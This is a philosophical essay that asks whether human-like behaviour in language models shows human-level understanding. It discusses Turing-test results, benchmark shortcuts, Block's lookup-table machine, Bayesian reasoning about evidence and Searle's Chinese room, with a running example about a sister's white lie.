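# Does behaviour that looks like understanding show human-level understanding in AI, and is predicting human motives a better test?

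## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given, such as a question, a half-finished letter or a page of code, usually well enough that people treat the result as a reply from someone. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Philosophers doubted for centuries that a machine could do this. Descartes held that no machine could answer sensibly whatever was said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". Millière and Buckner (2026) open their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, by remarking that language models now seem to challenge this claim. Whether a program that answers sensibly also understands is still in dispute.

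Suppose a user gives a model a short story she has just written. Marta comes home after two weeks away to find that her brother Ivan has repainted her kitchen as a surprise, in a dark green she can't stand. She tells him she loves it. The next day she books a decorator to paint it white on a Thursday, when Ivan is at work. The user asks why Marta lied. The model replies that Ivan had given up his time to please her and she didn't want to hurt him. It adds that she probably chose Thursday to avoid talking to him about it, though he will see the white walls eventually.

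Current models do produce answers like this. The psychological test Strange Stories asks people to explain why a character said or did something. Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o matched human controls on an adapted version. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people pairs of answers to such stories, one from a human and one from GPT-5, and the judges told them apart only modestly better than chance. This means the answers read like people's, which doesn't make them right. But in *TactfulToM* (2025), a test built around white lies, models had more trouble supplying the motive themselves than picking it from a list.

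The exchange about Marta raises three questions. Does the model understand why she lied? If so, does it understand as people do? And does either answer change what the user should expect of the model, for example when asking what Marta will tell Ivan once he has seen the walls? A reader could answer yes to the first and no to the second, or care only about the third.

### How a language model is trained

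Much of the argument depends on how developers make these programs. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called a weight. Training sets these weights, and nobody writes the rules by which the model answers.

Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme, in an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". In the first stage, pretraining, the network takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next:

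P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The training program then computes a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text so far is "To be or not to" and the next token is "be". If the network gave "be" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms); if it gave "be" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over text that often totals trillions of words. Inside the network, a mechanism called attention lets each token's internal code include information from the tokens around it, so the code for "bat" can lose its animal features when "baseball" appeared earlier.

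Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following requests. Given Marta's story and the question, it might answer, or it might produce four more comprehension questions, as if the page were a school worksheet. So developers train it further. In instruction training, they train it on examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers of "reasoning" models add another round, which teaches the model to write out its working before it answers. All of this training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining. For this reason, Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, objects to the picture of a neutral core with a polite filter on top.

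A simple training goal can give rise to complicated processing. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and therefore can't reason or understand. The inference leaves out the later training and mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann compare evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This reply seems right, but it only removes an objection. Researchers still have to examine a given model to find out whether its training produced complicated processing.

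A harder problem is that models have trained on a large share of everything people have written, including white lies, so the answer about Marta might owe more to many similar stories than to any understanding of her story. Models also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited, so literal copying can't be the whole explanation. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptical position, which is that models do well on cases close to the ones they trained on and become less reliable on cases further away.

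### Understanding, and what it is of

Philosophers often begin with the idea that to understand is "to see how things hang together". *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, who include psychologists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, also starts from this idea. It seems to follow that understanding concerns connections more than single facts, and that it comes in degrees. The philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to being able to answer the question "What if things had been different?" For example, someone who understands the story about Marta and Ivan has a view on whether Marta would have lied if Ivan had been a decorator she was paying, although the story doesn't mention it. As a working definition, to understand something is to grasp how it hangs together well enough to explain, infer and act in new cases. The dispute is about what more, if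 anything, understanding requires.

Understanding also needs an object, and the exchange about Marta contains three. One is the language, in which "it" in "she loves it" means the kitchen and "white" is short for a job in white paint. Another is the subject matter, decorating, where one coat can cover another and somebody has to let the decorator in. The third is a person, with wishes and fears that the story never states. Chen and colleagues open with the same division, asking whether language models understand language, teaching systems understand the material, and therapeutic systems understand their patients. Understanding one of these objects doesn't guarantee understanding the others. A program could parse every sentence about Marta and see nothing odd about Thursday. The standard for understanding may also vary with the object. Understanding someone's grief plausibly requires putting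 oneself in their place, which nobody expects of a person learning a programming language.

The word "model" also needs a definition. "Does it understand?" could be about language models as a class, one trained model, that model with internet access, or the model together with a person who coaches it through the problem. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others.

People confuse understanding with knowledge, intelligence and passing the Turing test. Knowledge, on the standard philosophical view, involves true belief, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. A person can also know that something happened without understanding it. Ivan might learn from a cousin that Marta lied and have no idea why. Intelligence is broader than understanding, roughly a capacity to cope with many kinds of problem. Many definitions of machine intelligence mention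 understanding, so arguments about one turn into arguments about the other. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone, began as a criterion of intelligence, and using it as a criterion of understanding requires a further argument.

Consciousness is having experiences of any kind. Some philosophers think certain kinds of understanding depend on it. Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter can use the word perfectly well but lacks the experience. Other philosophers see no general link. It is best to treat understanding and consciousness as separate questions until somebody gives an argument for joining them.

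### From a split field to a set of definitions

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022; journal version 2023) describes a split among AI researchers over whether these models understand language. Researchers had generally agreed that AI systems did not understand the data they processed in the way humans do, until large language models ended that agreement. One camp said the new networks truly understood language, if not yet at a human level, and pointed to tests on which the networks matched or beat people. The other camp said the networks had learned the form of language but not its meaning. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle.

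A 2022 survey asked researchers who work on language processing whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who replied, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Because the question was about what is possible in principle, the even split shows how little theory the field shared more than it shows what researchers thought of that year's models.

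The doubters had a good example in BERT, an early language model. One test gave it a short argument, for instance that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT then had to choose which statement fitted the argument, "grand theft auto is a felony" or "grand theft auto is not a felony". It scored nearly as well as people. Then a research group noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the correct choice. When they altered the test so that those words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

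Mitchell and Krakauer tied human understanding to concepts, meaning mental models that include knowledge of what causes what. They left three questions open. Is it a category mistake to speak of understanding in AI systems? Could these systems form something like human concepts without physical experience? And if they don't, could statistical correlations on a vast scale serve the same function, perhaps as a new and nonhuman form of understanding?

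The models they discussed, such as GPT-3, are long out of date, and some of the argument has changed with the technology. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of a debate over what language models can teach linguists, says it is hard to maintain that the leading models do not understand language at all, even for someone who thinks they understand it differently from people. Lin grants current models a good deal of "functional understanding", roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them the human kind. Positions like these leave most of the disagreement on the second question, whether models understand as people do.

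Answering the question also requires a standard for what counts as understanding. Chen and colleagues approach this through two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP returns the matching entry from a table of measurements, while EQUATION computes d = ½gt². On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, because the measurements reflect air resistance and the formula ignores it. Their two scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, agree on every fact about the programs but could disagree about which has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark could choose LOOK-UP, because he considers the score at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode could choose EQUATION, because she considers the score only indirect evidence of understanding, and EQUATION contains the actual relation between time and distance.

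On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as representations, algorithms or a working picture of the thing understood. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do. An ability-based account doesn't have to credit LOOK-UP with understanding, because LOOK-UP fails on times missing from its table and EQUATION doesn't. Either account can also require a certain history or experience. Suppose an AI therapist has worked with a patient called Alex, but sessions with a different, very similar Alex would have left it in exactly the same state. Anyone who says it understands only the Alex it has met is making history a requirement. The example of the mother and daughter illustrates the experience requirement.

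Both core accounts have problems. If a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but the person kept misapplying it, most of us would hesitate to say they understood it, so having the right contents is not enough. And no finite set of tests can determine how far an ability extends. Chen and colleagues don't choose between the accounts, but their distinction clarifies the claim that behaviour "establishes" understanding. The claim may mean that understanding consists of the right behaviour, or that behaviour is good evidence of something further. Critics of the first reading have to dispute a definition, while critics of the second can point to cases like BERT.

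### Competence and performance

Two terms that linguists and psychologists take from Noam Chomsky describe what went wrong with BERT. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is the behaviour seen on a given occasion.

A student who has memorised the proofs for an exam is asked to show that there are infinitely many prime numbers. She writes out Euclid's argument perfectly: if you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add one, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. The examiner then asks her to run the argument on 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The product plus one is 30,031, and she says it is a new prime. In fact it is 59 × 509. The proof shows that the number's prime factors are new, but not that the number itself is prime. Her perfect performance on the first question gave a false impression of her competence. The second question is no harder for a student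 who follows the argument, but it exposed the gap because she hadn't prepared for it.

Millière and Buckner describe two ways a language model can give the same false impression. The test items, or close variants of them, may have been in its training text. Or the model may have learned a surface pattern that happens to correlate with correct answers, as BERT did.

Tests can also miss real understanding, as when a student who understands a proof misreads the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares a child who fails a false-belief test because she doesn't follow the wording with a base model that can't reply in the required format but still gives the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be unequal, since human participants often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither. Passes and failures are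 therefore both weaker evidence than they look, and the remedy for both is to vary the question.

### The two claims

The first claim to be tested is that behaviour establishes human-level understanding. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Current models explain, infer and converse in ways that would show understanding in a person.
2. Behaviour that shows understanding in a person shows it in a machine too.
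3. So current models understand, and where their behaviour is as good as people's, their understanding is human-level.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Examiners trust exams because they know how students pass without understanding, and they set questions to catch it. A system trained on much of what people have written may have ways of passing that no student has had. Step 3 adds "human-level", which could mean scoring as well as people do or understanding in the way they do.

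The second claim is that what a system can reliably predict, do and bring about matters more than the right description of its inner states. Lin proposes a version of this, replacing "does it have a mind?" with the questions of which tasks a system can reliably perform and what kinds of agency people are quietly attributing to it. Chen and colleagues allow that performance may matter most for AI systems that serve as tools, but are less sure about those that serve as teachers, therapists and companions. One proposed practical test is how well a system models human motives, meaning the desires, aims and fears that move people to act, such as Marta's wish to spare her brother. The second claim is not fully separate from the first, because "reliably" covers stories nobody has written yet, and predicting how a model will do on those already involves a guess about its competence.

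## Whether human-like behaviour is evidence of understanding

Marta has never seen inside her brother's head. If someone asked how she knows that Ivan understands English, or paint, or her, she could only point to things he has said and done. Everyone is in this position with everyone else, and that gives step 2 of the first claim its best defence. In premises, it runs:

1. We credit other people with understanding because it best explains how they behave.
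2. Some machines now behave in the relevant ways.
3. No rival explanation of the machines' behaviour does as well.
4. So we should credit those machines with understanding.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. A doctor uses it when she diagnoses measles from a rash. It never gives certainty, because a better explanation may turn up later. Critics of this argument have attacked all three of its premises.

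### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing gave the idea its best-known form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague, since settling it by the ordinary use of words would amount to taking an opinion poll, and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in typed messages. The interrogator tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

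Turing considered the objection that a machine might produce the right words and feel nothing. He replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that anybody thinks is to be that person. In practice, he wrote, we follow a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He also compared the imitation game to an oral exam, used to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his imagined exam, a machine that has written a sonnet has to defend its choice of a summer's day over a spring day.

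The exam comparison seems to me the stronger of the two replies because it explains why questioning should reveal anything. But it works only if the candidate hasn't also picked up the answers to the follow-up questions.

### What the 2025 Turing test measured

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released results from a three-party version of the game in March 2025 and later published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each interrogator had two chats open side by side, knowing that one was with a person and the other with a program, and had to pick the human after five minutes. A separate replication allowed 15 minutes. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, some of them San Diego undergraduates and the rest recruited through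 Prolific, a website that pays research participants.

In one condition the researchers told the model to adopt a persona (a human character with a particular writing style), and in another they left the persona out. They also included two older systems for comparison, GPT-4o and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which follows hand-written rules. Each figure is the share of conversations in which the interrogator picked the program as the human.

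| System | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

When given the persona, both models passed by Turing's standard. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people, and they picked LLaMa 56% of the time, which was not statistically different from an even split.

It is less clear whether the pass is evidence of understanding. A perfect copy of a human would win half the time, so GPT-4.5's score of 73% means that it fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than the actual people did. ELIZA, which nobody credits with understanding, did about as well as GPT-4o, which matched human controls on the Strange Stories test. The persona instruction doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its weights, and it probably didn't double the model's understanding of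 English or of people.

The low scores without a persona may reflect a trained habit, since developers train these models to sound like helpful assistants, and a human spy would need a briefing too. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the score depends heavily on manner. Ben Bergen accepts this. He says the models won partly by making mistakes as people do, and he says of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." According to *Beyond the Turing test*, from CHIA, an AI centre at Cambridge, a recent article in *Science* proposes that evaluators stop asking whether a system can imitate or replace a human and instead ask whether its strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role.

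### The argument in its 2026 form

A better case for premise 2 includes much more than chat. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, answer their title's question with a yes. They are four San Diego academics from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and a different group from the Chen and colleagues of *Machine understanding*. (Their linguist is Leon Bergen, not the Ben Bergen of the Turing test.)

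They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This requires breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual person has either. It also doesn't require superintelligence, or a human way of working, since that requirement would rule out intelligent aliens by definition.

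They then sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in the university's account of the comment. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They argue that the best language models already meet the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much less evidence. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too."

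Some proponents of behavioural evidence state Premise 1 almost word for word. They argue that we judge whether a person understands by what she does and says and how she solves problems, not by examining her brain, and that we should judge machines the same way. They accept that no single test is decisive, but think the evidence accumulates across tests. When critics respond to each new success by pointing to something else that models can't do, these proponents call it "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

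This argument is about intelligence, and a further step is needed to show understanding. Even its link to Turing is looser than it looks. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out, in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, that Turing's paper hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title. Chen, Belkin and colleagues supply the further step when they reply to critics who say that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things are arranged and change. They answer that a system counts as having one as long as it can work out how things would turn out under other conditions. That is very close to Woodward's standard for understanding, so on an ability-based account little further argument is needed. Ali Hasan objects in the same discussion that this reply does not address John Searle's argument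 that a program could give all the right answers and understand none of them.

Several critics think the comment treats the wrong behaviour as evidence of understanding. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a letter they published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that "general intelligence" used to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that the comment replaces this with high scores on tests. Developers can train models to do well on tests. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot reported to have passed the Turing test, relied on superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. The three critics also cite a study of medical tests in which models stayed accurate with key inputs missing, which means their correct answers didn't depend on those inputs. The models then became unstable after small changes to the questions.

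Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, argues that the comment is inconsistent because it defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it human-centred bias to include what they do with their bodies. *Turing cycles*, a blog reply, questions whether "human-level intelligence" refers to a single thing. These are good objections to the word "general", but they do less to weaken the narrower claim that models behave, over a wide range of tasks, in ways we would attribute to understanding in a person. That part of premise 2 seems right to me.

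### Do we judge people by behaviour alone?

The philosopher Edward Feser criticises Turing's test by separating two meanings of "indistinguishable". Calling a machine's behaviour indistinguishable from a thinker's could mean that we can't tell the two apart, or that there is no difference between them. The first doesn't imply the second, just as a trick isn't real magic merely because nobody in the audience can see how it is done.

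Someone who relies on inference to the best explanation can grant this, because the argument treats behaviour as a sign of understanding, not as understanding itself. But the inference is weaker when observers know that the appearance was produced on purpose. People at a magic show, for example, rightly discount what they see because they know the conjuror means to fool them.

The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin turns this into an objection to premise 1, again at Daily Nous. He argues that we never judge people's understanding from what they say alone. We also know that they have human brains, that they grew up and went to school, and that nobody is feeding them answers by phone. Each of us starts from our own case and credits others with something similar because we have reason to think they work in a similar way. He compares this to judging fruit. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough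 to tell that an apple grew on a tree. It would no longer be enough if you learned that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit, and that some of their work might be on the shelf.

Holding machines to a stricter standard need not be prejudice, because an inference to the best explanation should take in all the available evidence, including a thing's origin. Maudlin would trust the same behaviour more from a silicon-based alien, which had presumably evolved, than from a product built by a large team of engineers.

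I think this defeats the comment's claim that fairness requires the same rule for both, but it doesn't show that a machine's behaviour is no evidence of understanding. In the shop with the false fruit, you wouldn't conclude that every apple was wax. You'd pick one up, smell it and cut it open. Maudlin claims more than his example supports. When another reader asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him that a system which worked very differently from us was intelligent, he replied, "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not." He based this on a thought experiment about a machine that stores all its answers.

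### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. The conversation has a fixed length, such as an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Clever programmers, given enough time, write out every conversation in which the second speaker's contributions make sense, and the machine stores them all. When the interrogator types an opening remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the reply that comes next. When the interrogator responds, the machine searches for conversations that begin with the three remarks so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

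Block's machine would pass any hour-long Turing test. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any sense in its replies belongs to the programmers. The machine is harder to dismiss than LOOK-UP, which failed on times missing from its table. Block's table has no gaps, so for that hour the machine has every conversational ability a test could detect.

How big would the table have to be? Take a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which is 10⁴, and count the strings of 100 words:

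(10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the programmers would need 10³²⁰ universes to store every 100-word string, with one string on each atom. Most of those strings are gibberish. But even if only ten of the 10,000 words could sensibly follow each word, 10¹⁰⁰ strings would remain, or 10²⁰ for every atom. An hour's conversation is also much longer than 100 words, and Marta's story alone takes about 50.

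A language model is tiny by comparison. One with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is too few for pure storage to explain its behaviour. When a user gives it a new story, it can't be looking up a stored reply to that exact story, except in rare cases where the text was in its training data.

They don't affect Block's point of principle. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is simply a capacity to respond sensibly, and for that the machine only needs to be a coherent possibility. If two systems could behave identically for an hour while only one understood, then understanding must involve something more than behaviour, such as how the system produces it. A defender of the ability-based account can say that the machine would fail after the hour was up. Block can reply that a longer table would cover the extra time, and that human conversations are finite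 too.

The thought experiment can't show that behaviour is poor evidence of understanding in the real world, because an impossible machine can't explain what an actual machine does. If anything, the arithmetic supports treating behaviour as evidence, since a small system that handles an enormous range of inputs must have some compact way of working out its replies.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes that a system knows a domain if the number of independent outputs it can produce grows without limit as the domain grows, while the system itself stays the same size. The size of the domain could be the number of digits in arithmetic or the number of tokens a language model generates. A table of sums fails this test because longer numbers need a longer table. The school method of adding and carrying passes because the same few rules work for numbers of any length. The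 definition usefully separates storing answers from working them out, but a mechanical adding routine with enough paper would also pass, and most people would want more than that before they said it understood addition.

So many kinds of system are possible between Block's table and a mind. A model might rely on millions of partial patterns, each covering many cases, without understanding how the things it describes are related. Maudlin believes language models work this way. He says they prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being bigger than the visible universe. But this argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point at issue.

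### Whether next-token prediction is a rival explanation

Perhaps the rival explanation that premise 3 overlooks is training, not stored answers. Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, that the comment treats minds and models as two black boxes that we can judge only by their output, when only the mind is one. He says we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do, but statistical optimisation of token prediction is already enough to explain what language models do. On his account, anyone who claims that models also understand must show that this mechanism can't fully account for their behaviour. Vannacci writes in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* that nobody has shown this, though he doesn't rule it out in principle.

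The demand is too strong. Everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, so no program could meet it, however much it understood. People would fail it too. If neuroscientists one day explained every word Ivan says by the firing of his neurons, Marta would have no reason to conclude that he had never understood her. The same behaviour can be correctly explained both by mechanism and by understanding.

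It is also unclear how much the known mechanism explains. Treating the training goal as a full account of what a model does repeats the redescription fallacy, and knowing the goal isn't enough to predict whether the model will work out why Marta chose a Thursday. In Johnson's article, Leon Bergen says of his own field that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci replies that a system can be complex without being mysterious, and that engineers know the architecture and the training goal even when they can't retrace the steps to a particular answer. But a rival explanation would have to describe those steps, and finding them requires looking inside the network.

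### A system that learned from human text

A better objection is that sounding human is weak evidence of understanding, because developers train language models to produce what people would write. A network that did this well would sound human whether or not it understood. This objection doesn't depend on the claim that the mechanism explains everything.

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Let U be the hypothesis that a system understands, and E the observation that it gives a human-sounding answer. Then:

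P(U | E) / P(not-U | E) = [P(U) / P(not-U)] × [P(E | U) / P(E | not-U)]

The left side is the odds that the system understands, given the answer. On the right, the first ratio is the odds before the answer, and the second is how strongly the answer supports understanding. Suppose, for illustration, that a system that understands would give a human-sounding answer 95% of the time. If a system without understanding would do so only 1% of the time, the answer multiplies the odds by 95. If training on human text raises that 1% to 90%, the same answer multiplies the odds by less than 1.06, and someone who doubted that the system understands should remain almost as doubtful.

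If an alien contacted us by radio and described grief recognisably without ever having read a human sentence about it, that would be striking. A recognisable description from a language model is less striking, because the model was trained on a vast number of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of treating these systems as human-like, reports that the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest call current AI systems "decoys". A decoy duck resembles a duck because somebody made it to, and the worry is that researchers will take good performance on a task for evidence of human-like cognition.

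In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a contributor says legal scholars find that language models decide cases more as law students do than as judges do. The contributor attributes this to models learning from written judgments, whereas judges often decide partly on grounds they never write down. If this is right, the models have learned how judges justify decisions better than how they reach them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus report a similar gap in ratings of news sources, where models often agreed with human raters on the classification but relied on different criteria. When evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts.

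Both examples show that matching outputs can come from different processes, which matters for the claim that AI understanding is human-level. Neither shows that models understand nothing, since a law student understands quite a lot of law.

But the objection assumes that a system without understanding could sound human nearly as often as a system with it, and this needs to be tested. It's plausible for short, familiar exchanges, since even ELIZA, which had no training at all, fooled some people. It is much less obvious for long conversations about unusual subjects. A network of limited size may be able to predict what people will write about kitchens, brothers and lies only by representing something of how these things work. In that case, P(E | not-U) would be low. The useful observations are ones we would expect to differ depending on whether the system understands.

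### Whether new problems settle it

Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" say these systems merely recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on anything truly new. New problems are an obvious way to test this claim. Chen, Belkin and colleagues think it has proved false, and point to models that have won olympiad gold medals and helped mathematicians prove theorems. Examiners set new problems for each olympiad, so a model can't simply recall the solutions.

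However, a test item can be new without being a new kind of problem. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons went on to sort pictures of the same kind that they had never seen. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite the experiment to show that success on new items doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning.

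Some contributors to Leiter Reports frame the question as whether language models only interpolate, filling in between known cases, or also extrapolate, going beyond them. One says there are strong theoretical reasons to believe they only interpolate, but adds that most of what people do, including in science, is interpolation too. A co-author of Millière's replies that the distinction breaks down for these systems. Each input to a network is a point in a space with a huge number of dimensions, where almost any new point lies outside the region that the training examples enclose. By that measure, nearly everything a model does with new text is extrapolation. It is also impossible to say precisely what the training examples cover when they include a good part of the internet. He prefers to ask whether models pick up new patterns from their input text, and whether researchers can find the procedures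 the models use.

Mathematics has produced the sharpest disagreement. By early 2026, models had contributed to solutions of several of the many problems Paul Erdős left behind. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, say that the models mostly searched and recombined existing techniques quickly, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. This judgment is about the first such results, and later proofs could overturn it. Even if it stands, I doubt it shows that the models lack mathematical understanding. Suppose the student who stumbled over 30,031 came back with a correct proof of an open problem that combined known methods. Her examiner would not complain that she had only recombined them, because choosing which known methods fit an unfamiliar problem is a large part of what people mean by understanding mathematics.

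Failures on new problems also need careful interpretation. Keller and Eisenmann criticise researchers who conclude from a model's failures on altered puzzles that it lacks an ability altogether. That inference works only if an ability is either fully present, at the human standard, or entirely absent, but people have abilities to different degrees. Anyone who holds this all-or-nothing view can also dismiss every success as memorisation, and then no result could count against their view.

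A user could run a small test of this kind by adding a custom to Marta's story. In her town, anyone who hears praise for a gift must give the same gift again within the month, so her "I love it" now commits Ivan to painting another room dark green. A model that repeats the usual pattern will answer only that she lied to spare his feelings. An answer that takes the custom into account should also mention the lie's unwelcome consequence, and may suggest that Marta forgot the custom. Very little existing text could supply that answer, so it would be stronger evidence of understanding than the original answer was, and correct answers to several such variations would be stronger still.

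New problems test understanding better in some subjects than in others. A proof can sound like a mathematician wrote it and still be invalid, so a model can't pass just by sounding right. When the question is about a story with a white lie, graders mostly judge the answer by what a sensible person would say, which is close to what the model learned to produce.

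## Whether a system trained on text can grasp what words mean

Suppose Marta asks a language model how to remove limescale from her kettle and gets good advice: boil water and white vinegar in it, wait half an hour and rinse it well. The model has never seen a kettle. If it was trained on text alone, its training data connected "kettle" only with other words. Some philosophers and linguists conclude that the word means nothing to the model, and that no number of correct answers about kettles would change this.

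### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people say no, even though that detail isn't in the story. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts said that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view "strong AI" and argued against it. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats programs as tools for studying the mind.

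The philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. The rulebook lists which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending in stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing by hand what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand a word of the stories.

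His argument needs four premises:

1. If strong AI is true, any system that runs the right program thereby understands Chinese.
2. A man who knows no Chinese could run that program by hand.
3. He still wouldn't understand Chinese.
4. If he doesn't understand it, nothing in the room does.
5. So running a program isn't enough for understanding, and strong AI is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* uses only two premises because it treats the man himself as the system that runs the program. Stating premise 4 explicitly shows where most critics object. A few dispute premise 3, but many more accept that the man doesn't understand and deny that this shows anything about whether the room does.

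Searle concluded that programs have only syntax, which is a set of rules that apply to symbols by their shape. He thought understanding also requires semantics, which is what the symbols mean, and that no amount of syntax could supply it.

### From the man to the room

The systems reply, which Searle heard from colleagues at Berkeley, is that the whole system understands, and the man is only one part of it. He does the job of a computer's processor, and the other parts are the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Premise 4 is certainly false as a general rule, because, as the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out, you understand English even though no neuron in your brain does.

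Searle found it absurd that a man and some "bits of paper" could together understand what the man alone did not. He also argued that if the man memorised the rulebook and all the symbols, did every calculation in his head, and left the room, he would contain the whole system and still not know which symbol means "hamburger".

This change doesn't repair the argument. Searle first inferred that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese because one part of it, the man, doesn't. He then inferred that nothing going on inside the man understands Chinese because the man himself doesn't, which is no more reliable. The philosopher Jack Copeland observed that something in our heads may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even though the catcher can't solve them. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980), one of the founders of AI research, called the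 man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll, after the characters in Stevenson's story. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole imagined people asking Searle's Chinese Room, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies wouldn't give Searle's height or say what he ate. So if anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about whether someone else understands them. Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out separate minds in one system.

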